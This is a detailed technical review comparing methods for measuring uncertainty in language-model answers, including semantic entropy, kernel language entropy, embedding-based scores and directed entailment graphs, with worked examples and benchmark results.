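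*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models through Semantic Graph Density* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) generalises the degree score. Its semantic graph density measures how densely the answers are connected, and uses the answers' probabilities to adjust each edge's contribution. In a plain degree score, a pair of improbable answers counts as much as a pair of probable ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method beat the best alternative by 1.52% in AUROC on CoQA and by 1.22% in AUARC on TriviaQA. The improvement may be small because probable answers are sampled more often, which already partly corrects for counting all pairs equally. The method also needs token probabilities, so it loses the advantage of working with black-box models. *Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) has a similar name but proposes a separate method, which rates each response individually.

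### Entailment against contradiction in practice

Lin and colleagues found that averaged entailment worked best in their experiments, although contradiction looks like the better measure on the bridge answers. They sampled 20 answers per question from OPT, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5, using 7,983 questions from CoQA, 9,960 from TriviaQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. GPT-3.5 marked the answers, and a human check found that its marks were about 95% accurate.

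One of their examples shows how using contradiction to measure uncertainty can fail. The sampled answers to why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating include "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". These are almost unrelated but don't conflict, so the contradiction version of the eigenvalue score indicated low uncertainty. The entailment version correctly indicated high uncertainty. Their explanation is that answers can avoid contradicting each other by being meaningless, whereas answers that entail each other have to agree on something.

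The following AUARC values are for predicting the average accuracy of the 20 answers. The first row is for rejecting answers at random, and the last is for rejecting them by their true accuracies, which gives the highest possible AUARC.

| | TriviaQA, LLaMA | TriviaQA, LLaMA 2 | CoQA, LLaMA 2 | Natural Questions, LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.612 | 0.762 | 0.787 | 0.441 |
| Number of groups | 0.788 | 0.914 | 0.837 | 0.576 |
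| Average word overlap | 0.803 | 0.917 | 0.893 | 0.619 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.792 | 0.940 | 0.893 | 0.624 |
| Eigenvalue score, entailment | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.902 | 0.636 |
| Degree score, entailment | 0.853 | 0.931 | 0.902 | 0.634 |
| Best possible | 0.870 | 0.965 | 0.969 | 0.776 |

The graded count of meanings did better than the count of groups in all four columns. Like Jaccard similarity, the word-overlap measure in the third row ignores meaning, yet it came within 0.02 of the entailment scores with LLaMA 2. Semantic entropy did best in one column. It was probably at some disadvantage in the others, because this comparison dates from 2023 and presumably used the original averaging formula, which Aichberger and colleagues later corrected.

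Lin and colleagues found that the eigenvalue, degree and eccentricity scores performed about equally well, and that the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of score. If a later method changes both the similarity matrix and the formula, an improvement is therefore more likely to come from the matrix.

Rating each answer separately should help, because the answers sampled for a question can include both right and wrong ones. Lin and colleagues report that the degree and eccentricity scores typically performed better when used to predict the correctness of individual answers. For LLaMA 2 on CoQA, however, eccentricity rose from 0.900 to 0.902 while degree fell from 0.902 to 0.898.

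In a test with LLaMA on TriviaQA, even three sampled answers were enough for a large improvement over random rejection. With 20 answers, keeping only the half of questions with the lowest degree scores raised accuracy from 62% to about 90%.

### Kernel language entropy

Averaged entailment does not distinguish contradictory pairs from unrelated ones, and the contradiction measure has the same problem with agreeing and unrelated pairs. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of the same name that uses all three labels. In its best-performing version, each ordered pair scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and an edge's weight is the sum of the scores for the two orders.

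Two answers that mean the same thing get a weight of 2. One-way entailment gets 1.5 if the reverse is neutral, two neutral labels get 1, and mutual contradiction gets 0. In Set 1, an edge of weight 1.5 connects the decade to each year, and no edge connects the two years. Set 2 has the same two edges of weight 1.5, plus an edge of weight 1 between "in 1926" and "in May".

The next step turns these weights into a kernel, a matrix of similarities that takes account of indirect connections as well. The Laplacian this time is the unnormalised one, L = D − W, and the kernel is the matrix exponential

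```
K = e^(−tL)
```

This is the heat kernel, which models heat flowing along the edges of the graph, faster where the weights are larger. If one unit of heat starts at answer i, the cell for i and j gives the amount that has reached j after time t. Two answers that are both close to a third can therefore be similar even without an edge between them.

The similarities depend heavily on the time t. At t = 0, no heat has moved, so every answer looks unrelated to the others. After a long time, heat has spread evenly across any connected graph, so all the answers look the same. To choose t without marked answers, Nikitin and colleagues draw graphs with more and more edges and avoid values at which the entropy collapses almost immediately. This gave scores similar to those from tuning on 100 marked questions per dataset.

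The last step divides each cell by the square root of the product of its two diagonal cells, and then by the number of answers. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are never negative and add up to 1, so one can put them into the ordinary entropy formula as if they were probabilities. This quantity comes from quantum physics, where it is known as the von Neumann entropy:

```
KLE = − Σ λ ln λ
```

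Semantic entropy is the special case of von Neumann entropy in which the matrix has zeros between answers from different groups, and every cell within a group of m answers equals the group's probability divided by m. Each group then contributes one eigenvalue equal to its probability, and the remaining eigenvalues are zero, so the two entropies are equal.

With the usual setting of t = 0.3, sets of three answers get these scores:

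| Three answers | Semantic entropy, strict rule | Eigenvalue score, entailment | Eigenvalue score, contradiction | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with the same meaning | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Set 2 | 1.10 | 1.83 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Set 1 | 1.10 | 1.83 | 1.5 | 0.98 |
| Unrelated but compatible | 1.10 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Three conflicting years | 1.10 | 3 | 3 | 1.10 |

Kernel language entropy is the only one of the four measures that gives each set a different score, and the order seems reasonable. But the scores for Set 1 and Set 2 differ by only 0.06. Three answers with the same meaning also score above zero, because at t = 0.3 the heat has not fully evened out among so few answers. For ten such answers, the score falls to 0.15, out of a maximum of 2.30.

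Nikitin and colleagues tested the method on 12 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five datasets, sampling ten answers per question. Counting how often each method won across the 60 combinations, they found that kernel language entropy did better than semantic entropy and the other baselines. Their detailed AUROC results cover the two largest models:

| | BioASQ | Natural Questions | SQuAD | SVAMP | TriviaQA |
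|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat: semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat: asking the model | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat: kernel language entropy | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct: semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct: asking the model | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
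| Falcon 40B Instruct: kernel language entropy | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

SQuAD is a reading comprehension dataset, used here without its passages. SVAMP consists of simple arithmetic word problems. The improvement over semantic entropy is large on SVAMP and BioASQ, and the one loss, for Falcon on Natural Questions, is small. With Llama 2, asking the model whether its answer was true did almost as well on four of the five datasets.

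In an ablation that changed one part of the method at a time, fixed weights for the three labels surprisingly worked better overall than weights based on the classifier's probabilities. The benefit of grading thus came from weighting the kinds of relationship differently, and the classifier's confidence in each label seems to have added little.

### Replacing the entailment classifier with embeddings

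An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so cosines can fill a similarity matrix without an NLI model. Liang and colleagues treat entailment, another language model's judgment and embedding similarity as alternative ways to define a semantic relation between outputs.

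Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024) measure uncertainty as one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*. This is the degree score with cosine as the similarity measure, except that it leaves out each answer's similarity to itself. They consider two-way entailment too strict. In their example, two answers describe mammals as warm-blooded animals with hair, and one adds "like humans and dogs". The classifier does not find entailment in both directions, but the cosine similarity is 0.927.

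They drew five answers per question from three small open models and report that the cosine score matched or beat semantic entropy on all three datasets. On Natural Questions, they compared the two scores at the threshold that worked best for each. With Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine score accepted 78% of the right answers and 26% of the wrong ones, while semantic entropy accepted 65% and 17%. The share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, a common measure of how well a threshold works, was 0.52 for the cosine score and 0.49 for semantic entropy. Much of the gain in accepted right answers therefore comes from a more lenient threshold.

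Grewal and colleagues also trained a version that estimates the uncertainty in a single pass of the language model, without sampling several answers. This saves much more computation than replacing the classifier but requires some extra training and access to the model's internals.

Two methods from 2026 keep an existing formula and replace only the entailment step. Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, use the heat kernel and von Neumann entropy unchanged, but calculate the weight of each edge from the distance d between two embeddings:

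```
w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)
```

The bandwidth σ controls how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. The evaluation covered six models with about 7 billion parameters and the five datasets that Nikitin and colleagues had used. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC was 0.793 for the proposed method, 0.792 for semantic entropy and 0.766 for the original kernel language entropy.

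Embeddings did about as well as strict grouping by entailment and better than the entailment-based kernel. The 0.001 lead over semantic entropy is not meaningful, particularly since Sankalpana and colleagues chose the bandwidth using results from the same models and datasets. The average AUROC was 0.794 at the chosen bandwidth of 0.1 but only 0.769 at 0.2, well below semantic entropy.

The best bandwidth was the smallest one tested. If the embeddings have length one, two answers with a cosine similarity of 0.97 get a weight of only 0.05 at this setting. Only near-duplicates then count as similar, which brings the method close to the yes-or-no grouping that graded similarity was supposed to improve on.

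The poor result for kernel language entropy is harder to explain, because all six models were among the 12 in the original experiments and the sampling settings were the same. The method's advantage might be limited to larger models, or depend on details of the prompts and marking. McCabe and colleagues also ranked kernel language entropy above every version of semantic entropy in their own comparison, so most of the evidence still favours it, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

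Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, return to grouping answers, this time by their embeddings. They pick several of the sampled answers as representatives and assign every other answer to the nearest one. They repeat this for different numbers of groups and select a number that makes the groups compact and well separated. The rest of the method is ordinary semantic entropy and still requires token probabilities. People can inspect each group's representative, which helps when a score looks wrong.

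The answers form a single group only if all their embeddings are nearly identical. Ten differently worded versions of one correct answer would therefore be split into at least two groups, a kind of mistake that semantic entropy was designed to avoid.

The method had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. With LLaMA 2 7B, it reached 0.801 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.784 for semantic entropy, but scored lower on SVAMP, with 0.868 against 0.878. Both differences are within the reported errors of 0.02 to 0.04. Raveendran and colleagues also tuned two thresholds for each model and dataset to maximise AUROC, which requires answers marked as correct or incorrect. Ordinary semantic entropy doesn't need these. The two studies from 2026 are not independent evidence, because they share several authors and report identical baseline results for the models they have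 in common.

Xia and colleagues were not proposing a method of their own, so their comparison is a more independent check. In their test on TriviaQA, average cosine similarity had a lower AUROC than average entailment probability.

Embeddings most clearly help by reducing the compute needed to compare answers. Comparing every pair of ten answers in both orders takes 90 runs of an NLI model, while an embedding model can process all ten answers in one batch. The total saving is modest, though, because sampling the answers takes more compute than comparing them.

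In exchange, embeddings lose the distinction between the three labels. A cosine is the same in both directions, which Sankalpana and colleagues consider an advantage because it avoids averaging two conflicting results. No particular cosine value indicates contradiction, either. "In 1926" and "in 1929" are about the same thing and differ by one digit, so an embedding model may well place them closer together than "in 1926" and "on 14 May 1926".

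The results on arithmetic are consistent with this weakness. In SVAMP, a right and a wrong answer may differ only in a number, and Sankalpana and colleagues embed each answer together with its question, so most of the embedded text is the same for every answer. On SVAMP, their method had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy for all six models and never beat the original kernel language entropy. Raveendran and colleagues' method did best on SVAMP with only one of four models. Entailment classifiers seem to work better on such answers. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems, Xia and colleagues found that the most confident fifth of answers were all correct, whether confidence was measured by average entailment or by semantic entropy.

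## What is lost when entailment is treated as symmetric

An NLI model gives two entailment probabilities for each pair of answers, one for each order. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, one answer is very probably a more specific version of the other. If both are 0.5, entailment is uncertain in both directions. The averaged-entailment matrix has the same entry, 0.5, in both cases.

Da, Chen and colleagues (2024) object to averaging for this reason. Their paper, *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*, proposes Directed Uncertainty Evaluation (D-UE), which keeps a separate number for each direction of entailment.

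Averaging the two entailment probabilities for a pair of answers discards the difference between them. Let a be the probability that the first answer entails the second, and b the probability of the reverse. The average, (a + b)/2, and half the difference, (a − b)/2, together determine both a and b. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average, 0.5, as two probabilities of 0.5, but half the difference is 0.4 in the first case and 0 in the second. For 20 answers, averaging reduces 380 probabilities to 190.

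The loss would be smaller with a perfect classifier. If every probability were 0 or 1, an average of 0.5 could only mean one-way entailment, so the matrix would still distinguish such a pair from equivalent or unrelated answers. It would lose only which answer is more specific. The two bridge sets would still have identical matrices, because they differ only in whether the middle answer is the most general (Set 1) or the most specific (Set 2).

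Strict grouping loses more information because it treats a pair with one-way entailment the same as an unrelated or contradictory pair. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027) give the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, and say that separate groups count probability twice. That isn't quite right, since the groups' probabilities still add up to one. The problem is instead that entropy treats the groups as mutually exclusive, even though a bridge that opened in the 1920s also opened in the early 20th century.

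Embeddings don't help recover the direction of entailment. Torres-Moreno and colleagues cite earlier work showing that symmetric measures such as cosine similarity are inadequate for relations such as the one from "dog" to "animal".

### Agreement or doubt?

Keeping the direction of entailment is useful only if we know how it should change the score. Suppose a model answers the bridge question ten times, with "in the 1920s" six times and "in 1926" four times. This could indicate agreement, since every answer puts the opening in the same decade, or doubt, since the model gives a year less than half the time.

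Both readings are reasonable, but they apply to different answers. All ten samples entail "in the 1920s", so they give no reason to doubt it, but only four entail "in 1926". If we measure confidence in an answer as the share of samples that entail it, the decade gets 1.0 and the year gets 0.4.

Average similarity gives 0.8 for the decade and 0.7 for the year, which hides most of the difference between them. With four samples of the decade and six of the year, it even ranks the year higher, at 0.8 against 0.7, although a year can't be more probable than the decade it belongs to. The directed shares for those samples are 1.0 for the decade and 0.6 for the year.

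General answers can support a specific one, but they also support the other specific answers that entail them. Suppose the probability that the bridge opened in the 1920s is initially 0.5, and the probability that it opened in 1926 is 0.1. If we learn that the decade is right, the probability of 1926 rises to 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The probability of every other year in the decade also doubles, so the general answer is evidence against 1931 but gives no reason to prefer 1926 to 1929.

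Dong and colleagues adopt the agreement reading. Their score, Logical Graph Uncertainty (LGU), counts general answers as support for the specific answers that entail them. LGU would be zero for the ten answers above, and also for nine answers of "in the 1920s" and one of "in 1926". Zero seems right if the program will return the decade, but much too low if it will return the year.

A model that leaves out a detail isn't necessarily unsure of it. It might omit the year, for example, because the question didn't seem to require it. In the BSkyB example, one of the three samples gave only the year, and it would be odd to conclude that the model was unsure of the day. Asking "On which day?" several times would be a better test of that.

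There is some evidence that models often get details wrong. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) mark answers against correct answers at several levels of detail. For example, "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to when Barack Obama was born. They found that models using standard methods of generating text tend to give specific answers, which are often wrong. Their alternative, DRAG, which adjusts the level of detail to the model's uncertainty, raised accuracy under this marking by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and by more for questions about rare subjects.

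Part of this gain is expected, since general answers are easier to get right. Yona and colleagues also measure how informative an answer is, because otherwise a model could score well by giving very broad answers, such as dating every bridge to the last thousand years. But the result suggests that a model can get a detail wrong and still get the more general answer right, and a single score for both would hide that difference.

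Measuring the level of detail alone wouldn't solve the problem, because entailment requires the specific answer to be a more detailed version of the general one. *Granuscore* (2026) includes a prompt for having a language model rate how fine- or coarse-grained an answer is, from 1 to 4. Such ratings could show that "on 3 June 1931" is more detailed than "in the 1920s", but not that the two answers conflict.

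### Support and mere compatibility

The contradiction version of the eigenvalue score already gives the two bridge sets different values without using edge direction, so the sets are a weaker argument for directed edges than they first appear.

Treating entailment as symmetric loses the distinction between an answer that supports another and one that is merely consistent with it. "On 14 May 1926" supports "in 1926", because it can't be true unless the bridge opened that year. "In the 1920s" is only consistent with "in 1926", because it would also be true if the bridge had opened in any other year of that decade.

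Here are two sets of four answers in which only this difference matters:

| Answer set | Share entailing "in 1926" | Share entailing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| "in 1926" once, "on 14 May 1926" three times | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| "in 1926" once, "in the 1920s" three times | 1/4 | 4/4 |

The first set fully supports "in 1926", while the second hardly supports it at all. But strict grouping splits both sets into a group of one and a group of three, so each has a discrete semantic entropy of 0.56. Their averaged-entailment matrices are also identical, with an eigenvalue score of 1.26. Neither set contains contradictions, and kernel language entropy starts from the same edge weights for both. Word overlap and cosine similarity might differ between the sets, but only because the wording differs.

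If we judge the most common answer in each set, as in the last column, the order reverses, and the second set gives its answer more support than the first does. Which set should have the higher uncertainty therefore depends on which answer is being judged.

D-UE and LGU each produce one number for the whole question and don't take the graded answer as an input. The answer graded in an experiment is often as detailed as the most common sample, but this isn't guaranteed. The case for using the direction of entailment is therefore stronger when we want a confidence for each answer than when we want one uncertainty for the question.

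### Is yes-or-no grouping the real problem?

Grewal and colleagues consider two-way entailment too strict because its decisions are yes-or-no, and they think a graded measure of similarity is enough to fix the problem.

Grewal and colleagues give an example of two answers that differ in how specific they are. The first says that mitochondria produce energy for the cells, and the second says that they provide energy to cells in the body. The classifier doesn't find entailment in both directions, which Grewal and colleagues attribute to the extra phrase "in the body". The cosine similarity is 0.974, so their score treats the answers as almost the same, and it makes no difference to the score which answer is more specific.

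A graded measure can also use the classifier's three labels. According to Liang and colleagues, Qiu and Miikkulainen's semantic density method measures the distance between two answers as the probability of contradiction plus half the probability of neutrality. With the invented probabilities given earlier for "in 1926" and "in the 1920s", the distance is 0.07 in one order and 0.54 in the other. Even the average, 0.31, is much smaller than the distance between two contradictory answers, which would be near 1.

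Dong and colleagues' results give this diagnosis some support. They compared a black-box version of LGU with kernel language entropy, which is symmetric but distinguishes degrees of similarity. Kernel language entropy had the higher AUROC in 29 of the 32 combinations of eight models (7 to 32 billion parameters) and four datasets.

Most of the differences were well within the reported margins of error, and the combinations aren't independent, because the models answered questions from the same datasets. But the result is too consistent to dismiss easily. When both methods used token probabilities, they ranked almost equally, with an average AUROC rank of 1.54 for LGU and 1.63 for kernel language entropy, where 1 is best.

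Comparing LGU with kernel language entropy can't show how much is lost when entailment is treated as symmetric, because the methods differ in more than direction. LGU keeps the direction of entailment but by default reduces each relationship to yes or no, while kernel language entropy drops the direction but keeps the degree of entailment. A fairer test would apply the same formula to the same entailment probabilities twice, once with the two directions kept separate and once with their average.

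Both diagnoses can be right. Graded similarity reduces the penalty for answers that differ slightly, and such answers may account for most of the errors that strict grouping makes in practice. But graded similarity still can't distinguish the two sets in the table above, because a symmetric measure gives the same value whichever answer entails the other.

### How common is one-way entailment?

If one-way entailment were rare, none of this would matter much. Dong and colleagues checked how many questions had at least one arrow between groups of answers, using DeBERTa to classify each ordered pair:

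| Dataset | Average over eight models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64% | 39% | 90% |
| BioASQ | 81% | 62% | 97% |
| Natural Questions | 88% | 73% | 99% |
| SQuAD | 93% | 83% | 99% |

These shares suggest that one-way entailment is very common, but they probably overestimate how often answers differ in precision. A question counts if it has at least one arrow, so even a low error rate can raise the shares substantially. Suppose ten answers form ten groups, which makes 45 pairs, and the classifier produces a false arrow for 2% of pairs. If the errors are independent, 60% of such questions will have at least one false arrow. With five groups there are only ten pairs, and the share falls to 18%. Real errors probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower both figures.

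The share varied widely between models. On TriviaQA, it was 90% for Falcon 7B Instruct and 48% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Part of the reason may be that Falcon's answers vary more and so form more groups, which creates more opportunities for both real and false arrows.

The classifier can easily miss one direction of entailment between two answers that mean the same thing, which leaves them in separate groups with a false arrow between them. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that missed entailments are a particular problem with short answers to TriviaQA questions.

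Some arrows can be correct but irrelevant to the question. Dong and colleagues asked for answers in brief but complete sentences, which leaves room for extra information. "The bridge over the river opened in 1926" entails "The bridge opened in 1926", but both give the same date.

Dong and colleagues tested whether the classifier's labels were logically consistent. In 4,863 cases, the classifier labelled A as entailing B and B as entailing C, and in 97.0% of these it also labelled A as entailing C. This doesn't show that the labels were correct, because a classifier that labelled every longer answer as entailing every shorter one would score 100%.

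Of 5,339 pairs that the classifier labelled as contradictory in one order, 92.8% had the same label in the other order. Contradiction is symmetric, so each of the remaining pairs must have at least one wrong label. This kind of order-dependent error can also make it look as though only one of two equivalent answers entails the other.

One of Dong and colleagues' examples seems to contain this error. The question is which Greek god gave Cassandra the gift of prophecy, and the answers include "Apollo", "the greek God Apollo" and "the god of prophecy, apollo". They describe these answers as equivalent, but the classifier left them in three separate groups. Semantic entropy was 0.17, while LGU was 0, which is possible only if one group entails the others, directly or through another group.

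LGU gives the better score here because the model is consistently right. But the improvement comes from joining paraphrases that the classifier should have grouped. Some of LGU's advantage over semantic entropy may come from correcting the classifier's mistakes on equally precise answers.

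## The directed entailment graph and its random-walk score

D-UE keeps the eigenvalue formula that Lin and colleagues used to count meanings, but applies it to a different matrix. Each direction of entailment has its own cell, so the matrix is no longer symmetric and needs a different graph Laplacian. Da and colleagues then average the result with an existing uncertainty score, so the method they tested supplements other scores.

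### Building the graph

Every sampled answer is a node. For each ordered pair, the NLI model's entailment probability is the weight of the arrow from the first answer to the second. Each answer also has an arrow to itself with weight 1.

Da and colleagues set the classifier's temperature to 3, which presumably means they divide its logits by 3 before applying softmax. This pulls the three probabilities closer together and makes the graph more symmetric. With the invented logits given earlier for "in 1926" and "in the 1920s", the two entailment probabilities change from 0.87 and 0.04 to 0.56 and 0.20, which reduces the difference between the directions by more than half.

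They next add the Jaccard similarity of the two answers, a measure of word overlap, to each weight. This similarity is the same in both directions, so it raises both arrows of a pair by the same amount. An answer's arrow to itself then has a weight of 2, with 1 from entailment and 1 from word overlap.

These are the matrices for the bridge answers, with the idealised entailment probabilities of 0 and 1. Each row contains the arrows that start from one answer, and the columns follow the same order as the rows:

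```
                     Entailment alone     With Jaccard similarity

Set 1
in 1926               1     1     0         2      1.25   0.33
in the 1920s          0     1     0         0.25   2      0.25
in 1929               0     1     1         0.33   1.25   2

Set 2
in 1926               1     0     0         2      0.2    0.33
on 14 May 1926        1     1     1         1.2    2      1.2
in May                0     0     1         0.33   0.2    2
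```

The two sets had identical averaged-entailment matrices. Their directed graphs differ, even without word overlap, because the middle answer has no arrows to the others in Set 1 but has two in Set 2.

### From arrows to a random walk

The out-degree of an answer is the sum of its row, or the total weight of the arrows leaving it. Dividing every cell by the sum of its row gives a matrix P whose rows each add up to one, so its cells can serve as the probabilities of a random walk. A walker on one answer moves to another with the probability in the corresponding cell, or stays put with the probability on the diagonal.

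With entailment alone, a walker on "in 1926" in Set 1 is equally likely to stay there or move to "in the 1920s", which it cannot leave. In Set 2, a walker on the full date has a one-third chance of staying, and otherwise moves to the year or the month and remains there.

If A is the matrix of weights and D has the out-degrees on its diagonal, the rest of the calculation is

```
P = D^(−1) A
L = I − P
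U = Σ max(0, 1 − λ)
```

where L is the random-walk Laplacian and the λ are its eigenvalues. Da and colleagues also add a tiny constant to the out-degrees to prevent division by zero.

They chose this Laplacian because the symmetric one requires a symmetric matrix. But the two Laplacians have the same eigenvalues on a symmetric matrix, so any difference between D-UE's eigenvalue score and Lin and colleagues' must come from the weights. The fairer test proposed earlier, which compares separate directions with averaged ones, therefore only needs to change the weights.

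### Complex eigenvalues

A symmetric matrix of real numbers has only real eigenvalues, but a matrix whose entries differ by direction can have complex ones, which contain a multiple of i, the square root of −1. The formula for U doesn't cover complex eigenvalues, because they are neither greater nor less than zero.

Suppose a noisy classifier finds a loop among three answers, giving a probability of 0.9 to each of the entailments from A to B, B to C and C to A, and 0.1 to each of the reverse entailments. The Laplacian, without word overlap, then has the eigenvalues 0, 0.75 + 0.35i and 0.75 − 0.35i. The score is 1.50 if a program drops the imaginary parts, 1.35 if it replaces each eigenvalue λ with its absolute value, and 1.85 if it takes the absolute value of 1 − λ.

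Estimated probabilities can produce such a loop, but correct labels can't, because answers that entail each other in a circle are equivalent, so the reverse entailments also hold. Since 20 answers contain many possible loops, complex eigenvalues are probably common, though usually with smaller imaginary parts than in this example.

In an appendix, Da and colleagues derive the equation that the eigenvalues must satisfy, but they don't mention complex solutions. They offered their code only on request, with a release planned after publication, so readers can't tell from the paper which rule they used. A routine written for symmetric matrices would hide the problem, because such routines usually read only one half of the matrix and would return real eigenvalues that belong to a different graph.

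Dropping the imaginary parts seems the most natural rule, because complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in a sum. As long as no eigenvalue has a real part above 1, the score is then the sum of each answer's weight to itself divided by its out-degree. Arrows to other answers affect this score only through their total weight, regardless of which answers they lead to.

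### What the entailment part measures

If every entailment probability is 0 or 1 and entailment is transitive, we can work out what the directed graph measures before accounting for word overlap. This derivation is ours and doesn't appear in Da and colleagues' paper.

1. Put answers that entail each other in the same group. If a group has m answers, they all entail the same d answers, counting themselves. Every nonzero cell in their rows of P is therefore 1/d.
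2. List the groups so that each one comes before any group it entails. All the cells to the left of a group's own block are then zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix with this shape are the eigenvalues of the blocks on its diagonal.
3. A group's block has m rows and m columns, with 1/d in every cell. One of its eigenvalues is m/d, and the others are zero.
4. An eigenvalue of P is 1 minus an eigenvalue of L, so it adds exactly its own value to U.

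The score is therefore

```
U = Σ m/d
```

with the sum running over the groups. Each group of equivalent answers adds its size divided by the number of answers it entails, itself included.

In Set 1, each of the two years entails two answers and adds 1/2, while the decade entails only itself and adds 1, so the score is 2.00. In Set 2, the full date entails all three answers and adds 1/3, while the year and the month each add 1, so the score is 2.33. Keeping the direction of entailment separates the sets, but it makes the compatible answers in Set 2 look more uncertain than the contradictory ones in Set 1.

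A most general answer always counts in full. It entails only the answers equivalent to it, so m equals d and it adds 1, however few answers are in its group. A more specific answer adds less because it also entails more general answers. The score thus counts the most general meanings and adds a fraction for every other meaning. Set 1 has one most general meaning, the decade, and Set 2 has two, the year and the month. The contradiction between 1926 and 1929 has no effect because contradictory and unrelated answers both have an entailment probability of 0.

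Here are the scores for the bridge sets and for three sets of ten answers. The last column gives the result if we reverse every arrow, so that each group's size is divided by the number of answers that entail it:

| Answer set | Averaged entailment | Directed | Arrows reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 (contains a contradiction) | 1.83 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Set 2 (all compatible) | 1.83 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
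| Nine "in the 1920s", one "in 1926" | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| Nine "in 1926", one "in the 1920s" | 1.13 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| Nine "in 1926", one "in 1931" | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If nine of ten answers name a decade and one names a year in that decade, the nine decade answers together add 9/9, and the year adds only 1/10 because it entails all ten answers. The total is 1.1. If nine answers name the year and one names the decade, the year answers together add 9/10 and the decade adds 1, for a total of 1.9. Averaging entailment over the two directions gives 1.13 in both cases.

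One could defend the order of the directed scores. If the model returns its most common answer, all ten samples support the decade in the first of these sets, but only nine support the year in the second. The size of the difference is much harder to defend, because one vague answer among nine precise ones raises the score to 1.90, nearly as high as the 2.00 for one answer that contradicts the other nine.

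The two sets of four answers from the previous section show the same tendency. The set with "in 1926" once and "in the 1920s" three times scores 1.25, while the set with "in 1926" once and "on 14 May 1926" three times scores 1.75. As before, which set should score higher depends on which answer we are judging.

Reversing the arrows puts the bridge sets in the order we expected, but that alone is no reason to reverse them. A single precise answer among nine vague ones would then count in full, which is reasonable if the program returns the precise answer but not if it returns a vague one. Da and colleagues say they use the out-degree to handle asymmetric weights, but they don't explain why they prefer it to the in-degree, and in these examples that choice determines which sets look uncertain.

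### Word overlap and softened probabilities

The full method also uses Jaccard similarity, which measures word overlap. With it included, Set 1 scores 1.92 and Set 2 scores 2.03. The compatible set still scores higher, but the difference shrinks from 0.33 to 0.12.

Softening the entailment probabilities reduces the effect of direction further. For the ten-answer sets, we can use the probabilities of 0.56 and 0.20 calculated above, while keeping the entailment between identical answers at 1:

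| Weights | Nine decades, one year | Nine years, one decade | Either set, directions averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised entailment | 1.10 | 1.90 | 1.13 |
| Idealised entailment and word overlap | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| Softened entailment and word overlap | 1.19 | 1.29 | 1.23 |

In the last row, which is closest to the method that Da and colleagues tested, the two directed scores differ by only 0.10. The two sets differ only in which answer is more general, so they should show the effect of direction clearly. The final score therefore seems to contain much less information about direction than the arrows do. This also limits the harm from counting general answers in full. The exact numbers depend on invented logits and very short answers, and a confident classifier would preserve more of the difference.

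### Averaging with another score

Da and colleagues say the directed score can be combined with any existing uncertainty score. The two scores have to be on a common scale first, because in a plain sum the one with the larger spread would dominate. With 20 answers, for example, an eigenvalue score can be as high as 20, while discrete semantic entropy can't exceed ln 20, or about 3.0.

They therefore convert each score to a z-score by subtracting its average over all the questions in the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. The combined score is the average of the two z-scores:

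```
combined = ½ · z(directed score) + ½ · z(other score)
```

Suppose the directed score has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while semantic entropy has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A question with a directed score of 4.5 and a semantic entropy of 0.6 has z-scores of 1 and −0.5. Its combined score is therefore 0.25, which makes it slightly more uncertain than the average question.

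The equal weights need no tuning on marked answers. But a z-score depends on the other questions in the dataset, so the same answer set can get a different combined score in another dataset. To score one new question, a program needs averages and standard deviations from earlier questions.

### The experiments of 2024

The experiments used Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5, both long superseded, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Da and colleagues took 7,983 questions from CoQA, 9,960 from TriviaQA and 3,024 from NLQuAD, whose questions need long answers. GPT-3.5 rated how well each answer matched the reference, and answers rated above 0.7 out of 1 counted as correct. Before building the directed graph, they had Llama 3 rewrite vague answers as full statements. All the results below include this step, which they call claim-level augmentation.

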